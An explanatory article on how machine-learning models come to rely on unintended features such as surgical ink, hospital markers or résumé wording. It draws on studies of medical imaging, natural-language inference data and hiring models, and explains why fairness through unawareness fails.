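# How AI systems come to rely on features their designers never named

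## Written rules and learned rules

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs comes from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Most image classifiers work this way, as do large language models and many systems that score applicants for loans or jobs. Training works for tasks where no one knows how to write the rule, but a trained model sometimes gets its right answers from something its designers never had in mind, such as the grass behind a cow or the ink a surgeon drew around a mole. When the grass or ink is missing or appears in the wrong place, the model gives wrong answers. Researchers call this fault the Clever Hans effect (after a horse), shortcut learning, or reliance on spurious correlations.

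Two programs judge from a picture whether a mole is a melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer. Comparing them shows at what point an AI system comes to rely on features its designers never named.

### A checklist and a network

Doctors once went by gross signs such as ulceration or bleeding, according to *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*. In 1985 a group at New York University proposed something better, which *Towards the automatic detection of skin lesion shape asymmetry* sets out: the ABCD rule. It tells people to look for asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a diameter greater than 6 mm. A programmer can turn the checklist into software almost line by line:

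```
points = 0
if asymmetry > limit_A:            points = points + 1
if border_irregularity > limit_B:  points = points + 1
if number_of_colours > limit_C:    points = points + 1
if diameter_mm > 6:                points = points + 1
if points >= 2:                    print("refer to a dermatologist")
```

The point scheme is only an illustration, but the four criteria are real. The programmer also has to write the code that measures something like asymmetry from pixels, which is most of the work. *Extraction of specific parameters for skin tumour classification* (2009) describes a system of this older kind, in which hand-designed measurements of the ABCD criteria feed an automatic classifier. Training may then set how much each measurement counts, but a person chose what to measure, and that list doesn't include ink or the make of the camera.

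In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on the raw pixels and disease labels of 129,450 clinical images. They used "no hand-crafted features", so unlike the programmer, they did not specify a border or a diameter. They took the images from 18 online repositories and Stanford's medical centre. For the labels, dermatologists arranged 2,032 diseases in a tree, and an algorithm divided the tree into 757 classes. The architecture, Google's Inception v3, fixes how layers of arithmetic connect but not the values of millions of numbers, called parameters. Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels.

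Esteva and colleagues rotated each training image by a random angle, so the direction a mole pointed could not help predict the disease. Designers can often block a feature like this once they think of it.

Written rules can also be bad. The D in ABCD is a fairly crude criterion. Of the 292 melanoma patients in *Suspected melanoma only when the lesion is greater than 6mm may harm patients*, 81 had tumours of 6 mm or less. A written program can also use a bad proxy. A lender's program might use the applicant's postcode and so sort people by race or income without naming either. But someone wrote the line that uses the postcode, and someone else can find it, argue about it and delete it. Deleting the postcode column from a learned model's inputs does much less, because the model can often rebuild the information from the other columns. *Micromelanomas*, a review of very small tumours, mentions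 a debate over whether to drop the D from the acronym. Nobody can hold the same debate about Esteva's network by reading it, because whatever the network does about size is spread over parameters that also do everything else.

### What training does

The parameters get their values from a training loop. Esteva's team started with Inception v3, which had already been trained on about 1.28 million photographs of everyday objects. They replaced its final layer with a new one for skin diseases, then used the loop to adjust the parameters in every layer.

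1. The software takes some training images and shrinks each to 299 by 299 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, an image is now a list of about 268,000 numbers.
2. The network multiplies and adds its way through the layers and puts out a probability for each of the 757 classes.
3. The software compares those probabilities with the label and computes the loss. If the label is melanoma and the network gave melanoma a probability of 0.1, the loss is high; at 0.9 it is low.
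4. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
5. The software nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes back to step 1 with other images.

After enough rounds the network's outputs mostly match the labels. But suppose blue surgical ink appears more often in the melanoma pictures than in the harmless ones. A nudge that raises the melanoma output when blue ink is present will then lower the loss, so step 5 applies it, just as it applies a nudge that raises the output when a ragged border is present. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) represents each example as an input, a label and a spurious attribute, such as the ink, and the attribute does not appear in the loss. The loss depends only on the output and the label, not on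 how the network got from the picture to the output.

### Why a good test score leaves the rule open

Before designers trust a network, they test it on images it was not trained on. They normally split one collection at random into training and test images, so that both sets come from the same sources in the same proportions. This is an in-distribution, or i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), test. An out-of-distribution test uses data collected differently, for instance at another hospital.

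On 1,942 biopsy-confirmed test images, Esteva's network performed on a par with at least 21 dermatologists. In each of three diagnostic tasks, it had a better than 91% chance of ranking a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. To prevent leakage, the team's software linked pictures that seemed to show the same lesion and kept each linked group on one side of the split between training and validation data. No lesion in the test sets appeared in either. These precautions stop a network from scoring well by remembering lesions, but they don't stop it from relying on ink. If ink goes with melanoma throughout a collection, it also does so in the held-out part, so a network that uses ink to identify melanoma will score well on both parts.

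*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives one of the simplest clear examples of this. The researchers trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than guessing. It had learned to classify the pictures by the position of the object rather than its shape.

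A classifier can label every training picture correctly as a star or a crescent without containing anything that corresponds to a point or a crescent. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, which is +1 in the top-right and bottom-left quarters and −1 elsewhere, then adds up the results. It labels the picture a star if the total is positive.

Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible decision rules into four levels, each a subset of the one before. For each level, the table shows how rules perform if they belong to that level but none after it.

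| Level | Training data | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test | Star-and-moon example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Any rule at all | fails | fails | fails | "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| 2. Solves the training data | passes | fails | fails | memorising the training pictures |
| 3. Also solves the in-distribution test | passes | passes | fails | location; or counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller |
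| 4. The intended solution | passes | passes | passes | shape |

An ordinary test set is designed to separate level 2 from level 3. It cannot separate level 3 from level 4, because rules at both levels pass it by definition. The difference shows only on data where location no longer predicts shape, and someone has to think of location before they can make such data.

A feature is any property of the input that a model's output can depend on, whether or not people have a word for it. In this example, shape is the core feature, the one the designers meant the model to use. Location is a proxy feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the designers meant. The link between location and label is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but might not hold where people use the model. Which feature counts as core depends on the designers'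 purpose, not on the pictures. Someone who wanted to detect shapes in the top-right corner would treat location as the core feature and consider the same network partly successful.

The researchers' paper lists four things that influence whether the network learns location or shape: the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation procedure. A footnote adds that a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, could not have taken the location shortcut at all. *Shortcuts*, their 2020 magazine version of the argument in The Gradient, therefore seems too strong when it says that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer one, since both are valid under the training set-up. Still, none of the four factors specifies what the designers wanted.

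Chance plays some part in which features a model relies on. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. They trained five copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seed, then trained each copy further 20 separate times, with different seeds, to score how similar two sentences are. On the ordinary test, the resulting models performed similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then checked whether each model scored "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They did the same for many other professions and compared the differences in score with the real share of women in each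 job. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Test accuracy was a poor guide to which models had the strong gender association (rank correlation 0.21, with an interval reaching down to zero).

D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar test on ten skin-condition classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Accuracy within particular skin types varied more from model to model than overall accuracy did. This is weaker evidence than the BERT results. Sampling noise could explain most of the extra variation, with one skin type as a possible exception (p = 0.03), and they call the analysis exploratory.

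### Encoding and reliance

People say that a model "cares about" a feature such as skin tone or ink. The phrase is harmless if it means that the model's output changes when someone alters only that feature of an input and runs the model again. "Reliance" is the stricter word for this, and it implies nothing about experience.

Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested the effect of ink in *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2019). They photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without marks from a violet surgical pen, and ran both sets through a network approved for use as a medical device. Without ink, the network correctly identified 84.1% of the harmless moles as harmless. With ink, it gave the same moles higher melanoma scores and flagged more of the harmless ones as cancer. Ink is convenient to test because a person can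 add it without changing the mole. Skin tone is much harder to vary alone, since a darker background also changes how the edge of a lesion looks.

Encoding a feature is a weaker property than relying on it, and the two are easy to confuse. A model encodes a feature when someone can read that feature out of the model's internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass along. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why a model can encode a feature without relying on it. The last layer of a network makes its prediction by weighting and adding the numbers it gets from the layer before, and information can be present in those numbers without affecting the sum. They illustrate this with coloured shapes, which can be put into numbers. Suppose the network represents each picture by two numbers,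 x₁ and x₂. Orange pictures have a high total x₁ + x₂ and blue ones a low total, while crosses have x₁ above x₂ and circles have it below. A last layer that names the colour just adds the two numbers. Anyone can recover the shape by subtracting x₂ from x₁, so the model also encodes shape. But if a cross is replaced with a circle of the same colour, and x₁ falls by the same amount that x₂ rises, the total doesn't change, so the model doesn't rely on shape to name the colour.

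Something like this seems to happen in real networks. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) scored how well a simple classifier could read patient characteristics from six networks' activations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sex scored 0.942. When they subtracted the linear trace of sex and retrained the classifiers that detect chest findings, performance on the same scale fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read out, at 0.774, but subtracting it lowered performance by 0.018. The method changes the activations rather than the image, and it tests only linear use. A more flexible decoder could still recover sex from the edited activations, with a score of 0.97. The models may therefore still rely on sex, but the study shows that how easily a feature can be read out is a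 poor guide to how much the predictions depend on it.

### The horse

The name Clever Hans comes from a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a schoolteacher, exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof, and he was usually right, even when strangers asked the questions. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him and reported the results in *Clever Hans*. When shown a number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time if nobody present did. He answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but 6% when large blinders blocked his view. Hans started tapping when the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof after asking, and stopped when the questioner's head jerked up slightly at the last correct tap.

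In an ordinary performance, the questioner knew the answer and stood in full view, so the head movement always coincided with the correct number. Asking more questions of that kind could not have shown which of the two Hans was responding to. Pfungst deliberately separated them. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

The difficult part was finding the right movement to vary. Von Osten believed that the horse, Hans, relied on hearing. Another regular questioner, a Mr. Schillings, had tried to disturb Hans with movements of his own and failed, so he could naturally have concluded that the horse ignored visual signs. But Schillings had been varying the wrong movements. Pfungst later found that sideways head movements and nearly all hand movements had no effect.

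## How unintended correlations get into training data

Correlations get into training data without anyone intending it, just as nobody intended to teach Hans about head movements. Some come from how people collected the data or wrote the examples, some from things that really occur together, and some from the designers' choice of label.

### How people collected the data

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines on inpatient wards, which probably explains part of the gap. Labeling could also contribute, since different software extracted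 each hospital's labels from radiologists' reports.

The hospital where an X-ray was taken predicted its pneumonia label. The researchers scored models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (guessing scores 0.5). A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one scored 0.861. It scored this high because, given the hospitals' case counts, about 73% of such pairs have the X-ray with pneumonia from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH, and the rule ranks all of these correctly. In another 25%, both X-rays are from the same hospital, and the rule gets half of them right.

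A network can use this rule only if it can tell from the image which hospital an X-ray came from. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from either one. The left and right markers on the X-rays were one strong clue, but many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It could do better on the combined test because that test includes all those easy pairs from different hospitals. On the Indiana images, its AUC was 0.815.

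An object in the picture can also correlate with the label. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) studied skin images from a widely used public archive. Colour calibration charts appeared in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. The researchers trained a standard network on these images, then pasted charts into 361 test images of malignant lesions. The network caught 88.6% of these cancers without the charts but only 19.1% with them. Filling the same areas with artificial skin caused no such drop, so the charts were not just covering up something important.

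Removing charts from benign images had a smaller effect. The share that the network correctly called benign fell from 99.9% to 78.8%, so it was using other information too. Nauta and colleagues then painted the charts out of the training images and retrained the network. Pasted charts still cut the share of cancers it caught, from 83.9% to 51.2%. The retrained network had seen no charts in the skin images, so it could not have learned from them that charts go with benign moles. The researchers suspect that unfamiliar objects make its answers unreliable. If so, the correlation may not explain all of the first network's much larger drop with pasted charts.

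Dark image corners may be another such clue. In *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*, Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021) tested melanoma classifiers on images from a Portuguese hospital, most of which had dark corners. The classifiers recognised only 30.9% of the harmless moles as harmless. This rose to 65.8% after the researchers cropped out the corners, while the share of melanomas caught barely changed. Cropping also changes an image's resolution and can remove part of the lesion, so this is weaker evidence than the pasted charts.

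Unintended correlations can also come from differences between recording devices, which can be hard for people to see. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that results. They examined four machines of the same model and found differences in noise, laser energy and worn or broken sensors. They corrected the images from two of the machines for the known faults, but a network could still tell perfectly which of the two an image came from.

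The team then trained classifiers to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that often affects the legs. Each training set had 96 people, half with the disease and half without, and half from each machine. Only the correlation between machine and disease varied, which the researchers measured with the phi coefficient, φ. With groups of equal size, φ is the share of people on machine 1 who have the disease minus the share on machine 2. If 12 of the 48 people on machine 1 have it and 36 of the 48 on machine 2, then φ = 12/48 − 36/48 = −0.5.

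The classifiers trained at φ = −0.5 did well only on test data where the correlation was at least as strong and in the same direction. Their AUC fell steadily as the correlation weakened and then reversed, while the AUC of classifiers trained at φ = 0 stayed stable. Bias was already visible when φ was 0.25 in either direction, which means 30 people with the disease on one machine and 18 on the other. Each of these training sets had equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so balancing the labels isn't enough to prevent the bias.

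Bender and colleagues created these correlations by choosing whom to include. In the clinical data they started from, machine and disease were almost unrelated (φ was about 0.05). But they describe how such a link could arise in a real study. Hospitals with different machines may have different shares of sick patients, or a clinic may scan its patients and its healthy volunteers at different times as its sensors wear out. The two machines in their study were different versions of the same model, so identical machines might differ less.

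### Things that really do go together

Some correlations in training data come from the world itself rather than from how the data was collected. Cows appear on grass in photographs because they live on grass, and some genetic changes occur together in tumours. In colorectal cancer, mutations in the BRAF gene often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. Tumours with MSI tend to look distinctive under a microscope, with many immune cells and a lot of mucus. A network that learns to predict BRAF mutations from microscope slides can therefore classify many tumours correctly by recognising MSI.

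In 2026, University of Warwick researchers tested how far AI predictions of cancer biomarkers depend on accompanying features. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). Models that detected microsatellite instability (MSI) in colorectal cancer did worse when the researchers compared only tumours that shared other linked molecular features. Accuracy also fell when they compared only tumours of the same grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look. For some predictions, the models scored just over 80%, compared with about 75% for grade alone, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*.

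Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, had already found much the same thing with a different network. Their main test set shows how closely BRAF and MSI go together:

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tumours with MSI | 96 | 81 |
| Tumours without MSI | 39 | 429 |

Someone could predict BRAF mutations without looking at the slides by ranking every tumour with MSI above every tumour without it. The top group would contain 71% of the tumours with a BRAF mutation and 16% of those without one, giving an AUC of 0.78, the same as the network's.

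The network seems to have detected something more specific in addition to MSI, because among tumours without MSI, it gave slightly higher BRAF scores to those with the mutation. But it also gave a tumour with MSI and no BRAF mutation a score of 0.95 out of 1 for that mutation.

The Warwick researchers call this kind of prediction a shortcut. Gustav and colleagues dispute at least the word, describing the look of MSI as "an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder". Which description fits depends on what the prediction is for. The look of MSI is useful evidence for deciding which tumours to send for genetic testing first, but it is a poor substitute for a test when choosing a drug that targets BRAF, because going by MSI alone would give the wrong answer for 120 of the 645 patients in the table.

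Testing at another hospital exposed the pneumonia network's problem but would probably not expose this one. BRAF mutations and MSI tend to occur together in colorectal cancer generally, and they still did in the 645 patients, who came from different studies than the training patients. Testing separately on tumours with and without MSI would expose the problem.

### The habits of people who write examples

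In some datasets, people write the examples to fit the labels. Natural-language inference is the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the hypothesis is called neutral. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. The worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" as the contradiction, and for the neutral hypothesis wrote that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family.

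To build the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that was true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was false. Adding "not" is a quick way to make a sentence false, and adding a purpose is a quick way to make it something that might or might not be true. Over many thousands of examples, these habits make the wording a clue to the label. "Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data" (2018) reports that a simple text classifier trained only on the hypotheses got about 67% of the SNLI labels right, where guessing would get about a third. The classifier never saw the premises, so it must have been using the wording of the hypotheses.

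The same dataset still contains these clues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" were the top signs of a contradiction for a model that saw only the hypotheses. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes classifiers that predicted labels well from hypotheses written by language models, without seeing the premises. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on other language models' sentences than on SNLI, so the language models seem to share writing habits.

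This evidence covers one kind of task, and newer benchmarks for other tasks may not have the same fault. *HypoNLI* (2020) suggests avoiding this fault by encouraging workers to vary their wording, filtering the dataset, or collecting it over several rounds, but warns that these measures take more time and money.

### The choice of label

Sometimes designers choose a label that differs from what they want to know. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, so the designers trained the program to predict each patient's medical costs.

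Sick people generally cost more, but the American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. The program therefore gave Black patients scores that were too low for their needs, even though race was not among its inputs. To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

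The hospital program's designers chose cost as a proxy label, meaning a stand-in for what they wanted to predict. A calibration chart is a proxy feature, which nobody chose. Anyone can question the use of cost because it is in the specification, like the postcode in a lender's written program. No specification of the skin classifier mentions charts, but a network that relies on them makes errors when a chart appears beside a melanoma, and comparing its predictions with its labels reveals those errors. The same comparison might not reveal the hospital program's fault, because the program could predict cost perfectly for every patient and still select the wrong people.

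A proxy label can also lead a model to use proxy features that its designers never named. The designers chose cost as the label, and any input that reflects trouble getting to a doctor helps predict cost. Training can therefore make the model use that input and give lower scores to people who have such trouble, though the designers did not ask for this.

### Why more of the same data keeps the correlation

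More data shrinks correlations that are due to chance. If machine and disease are unrelated, φ will typically be about 0.1 away from zero in a random sample of 96 people and about 0.01 away in a sample of 9,600. But if pneumonia appears in 34% of one hospital's X-rays and 1% of another's, a million more X-rays collected the same way will have about the same percentages, and so will any test set that the designers split off from them.

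Zech and colleagues tested the effect of the correlation separately from the amount of data. They assembled several groups of 20,000 patients, each with half from Mount Sinai, half from NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the network did about equally well on new patients from those hospitals and on the Indiana X-rays. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on new patients from the same two hospitals, but not on the Indiana X-rays.

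Data from a new source may still help. In Indiana, the network trained on the full data from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.756 for the one trained only on Mount Sinai's data and 0.725 for the one trained only on NIH's. Indiana had just 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the differences could be due to chance. But someone who saw only the score of 0.931 on the combined test data would have expected the network to do much better in Indiana.

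Bender and colleagues removed the link between machine and disease by leaving people out until the disease was equally common on both machines. The resulting classifiers showed no significant difference between the machines. The researchers warn that doing this with an already small dataset can make predictions less reliable. Collecting more examples of the rare combinations, such as NIH patients with pneumonia, would weaken the correlation without discarding data.

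## How a model recovers an attribute that was left out of its inputs

A model can use a correlation in its training data only if it can infer the feature from its inputs, as the pneumonia network inferred the hospital from the X-ray. Designers who don't want a model to use gender or race therefore often delete that attribute from the inputs, which is called fairness through unawareness. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) summarizes the usual objections that deletion can make the model less accurate for everyone and that it often fails to prevent discrimination, because the other inputs can still indicate who belongs to which group.

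*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) uses the term redundant encoding for cases where an omitted attribute can be inferred from other inputs. In redlining, a well-known example, lenders turned away whole neighbourhoods, and so turned away the Black people who lived there without asking anyone's race. The lenders knew that neighbourhood indicated race, but a redundant encoding can have the same effect when nobody has recognised it.

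### Deleting a column

Deleting the line `if gender == "F": score = score - 1` from a hand-written hiring program ends the penalty, because the rest of the program doesn't change. But when someone deletes the gender column from a learned model's inputs, the model is retrained on the remaining inputs, which can change their weights.

Suppose a company trains a hiring model on its past decisions, in which it hired 60% of the men who applied and 30% of the equally qualified women. Half of the applicants were women. The company removed the gender column, but the applications still contain clues such as hobbies and choice of verbs. Each clue appears in 60% of women's applications and 40% of men's, and has no bearing on the job. Among people of the same gender, the clues are independent of each other. The table shows what happens if the model predicts the past decisions as well as its inputs allow.

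| Inputs | Share of applicants whose gender the inputs identify | Average predicted chance of hiring, women | Average predicted chance of hiring, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No clues | 50% (guessing) | 45% | 45% |
| 1 clue | 60% | 44% | 46% |
| 5 clues | 68% | 42% | 48% |
| 25 clues | 85% | 37% | 53% |
| 101 clues | 98% | 31% | 59% |
| The gender column | 100% | 30% | 60% |

Each clue in an application multiplies the odds that the applicant is a woman by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each missing clue divides them by 1.5. An applicant with 15 of the 25 clues lacks the other 10, so the odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is an 88.4% chance of being a woman. The best prediction for this applicant is 0.884 × 30% + 0.116 × 60%, or about 33%.

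The company hired slightly fewer of the applicants who had any given clue, so training gives each clue a small negative weight. Someone who inspected a single weight would see little wrong with it, but the weights add up, and the model need not work out anyone's gender as a separate step.

Deletion removes most of the gap between women and men when 5 clues remain, but almost none when 101 remain. Real clues overlap, so each new one usually adds less than in this table, but real datasets can have far more of them. In the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A browsing history contains many such weak clues.

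### Résumés without names

Amazon tried to block such clues one at a time. According to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a team at the company began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained 500 models for different jobs and locations on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. Each model learned to recognise about 50,000 terms.

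By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Amazon made the programs neutral to these terms, but tens of thousands of other terms remained. One person told Dastin that the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

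Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Besides showing gender bias, the models recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. The account comes from five people who spoke anonymously, and gives no figures for how much any term counted. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about gender survives in a résumé after the obvious signs are removed. They had language models write German résumés from 30 real job-seekers' profiles, combining every profile with the same 40 names so that men and women had identical qualifications. They then deleted the names and personal details and made gendered job titles neutral. *Beraterin* (female consultant) became *Berater*, and *Fachmann*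 and *Fachfrau* (male and female specialist) became a single term.

A simple classifier that used only word frequencies could still tell the men's résumés from the women's. Its AUC was 0.900 for résumés written by GPT-4o-mini, 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.754 for an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. The most consistent clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more for women. GPT-4o-mini used *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau* more for men. Merging those two words hid which of them a résumé had contained, but not whether it had used one of them or *Fachkraft*.

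The same method barely distinguished German names from Turkish ones, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54, so an attribute doesn't always leave usable traces. Leininger and colleagues also warn that recovering gender is not evidence of discriminatory hiring.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, asked 18 language models to infer gender and ethnicity from résumés without names. They started with 100 computer-generated résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with a particular gender and ethnic group. They scored the answers by F1, which penalises both missed and false identifications and is 1 for perfect answers. The models scored 0.911 to 0.980 for gender and 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity.

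The researchers then gave one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, different amounts of this information. For gender, it scored 0.472 with none of the additions and 0.474 with languages alone. Then adding activities raised the score to 0.774, volunteering to 0.861, and hobbies to 0.980. For ethnicity, languages alone raised the score from 0.130 to about 0.97.

These clues were stronger than most in real résumés. Tan and colleagues chose them to match stereotypes, such as building custom PCs for men and baking pastries for women, and volunteers who saw all of them scored 0.96 at identifying gender. But when the models scored candidates for a shortlist, they ranked the men's versions above the women's in all four ethnic groups.

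### Race in vital signs and X-rays

Medical measurements can encode race even when they seem unrelated to it. In *Bias in vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) compared 844 Black and 844 White intensive-care patients matched on age, gender, diagnosis and severity of illness. The two groups' typical readings were close. Heart rate, for instance, was typically 87 for Black patients and 84 for White patients. But a model given only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen could predict race with an AUC of 0.74.

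Much of this information came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and whose readings are affected by skin colour. A model with these readings, plus heart and breathing rates, had an AUC of 0.72. When the researchers replaced the oximeter readings with oxygen readings from a line in an artery, the AUC fell to 0.60. A hospital could delete race from its records and still have oxygen readings that partly reflect skin colour.

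X-rays are a harder case, because no one has found what in them reveals a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally believe that they can't tell this from an X-ray. On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks had AUCs from 0.91 to 0.99, including when the researchers trained them on one collection and tested them on another. Other networks had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 on whole chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

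Perhaps the networks were detecting something familiar that differs between the groups on average, such as body size or disease. The researchers checked how well these characteristics predict race without any image:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
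| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

The researchers also tested the networks on groups of similar patients. If the networks had depended on body size, they should have done worse among people of similar body-mass index, but their AUC was still 0.92 to 0.99. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, it was 0.91 to 0.95. Bone density differs on average between Black and White patients, so they cut off the brightest part of the image's range, where dense bone appears. The AUC for identifying Black patients was still about 0.95. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment also did well, so differences between machines don't seem to explain the result.

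When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore carry some of the information, or the balanced dataset may have been harder to learn from.

The researchers next damaged the images to find out where the information was. A low-pass filter blurs an image by removing fine detail, and the networks' performance dropped sharply only once the blur was severe. A high-pass filter removes broad shapes and leaves edges and texture, and the networks still did well on filtered images that the team's radiologists could not even recognise as X-rays. At a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels the AUC was above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than guessing.

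The team also could not trace the information to one part of the image. They divided each X-ray into a three-by-three grid and found that removing any one square made little difference. In most cases, networks could predict race nearly as well from a single square as from the whole image. Covering the areas that seemed most important to a network lowered its AUC, but never below 0.67. Networks could also predict race from the lungs alone or from everything but the lungs, though less well than from the full image.

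Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature responsible for the result. The abstract states that detection is not due to proxies for race, but the evidence doesn't fully support this claim. They could rule out only what they had measured, and they acknowledge in the discussion section that a combination of the tested features and others could be partly responsible. Features that each reveal little about race could still be enough to predict it when combined, like the clues in the job applications.

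In later work, networks could predict race very accurately from single MRI images of the heart. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* traces most of the information about race to features outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and flaws in the image. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images, and fell when they cropped tightly around it. This doesn't explain how networks predict race from chest X-rays, where no single region was necessary.

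Developers cannot remove race from an X-ray as they would delete a column from a table. Filtering or cropping the image enough to hide race would probably also hide the disease. Although a network can recover race from X-rays, this does not show that a network trained to diagnose disease relies on it.

### Which attributes could become shortcuts

A dataset may encode dozens of attributes, most of which will not predict the label. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called G-AUDIT for finding the attributes that could become shortcuts. It gives each recorded attribute two scores before anyone trains a model for the actual task.

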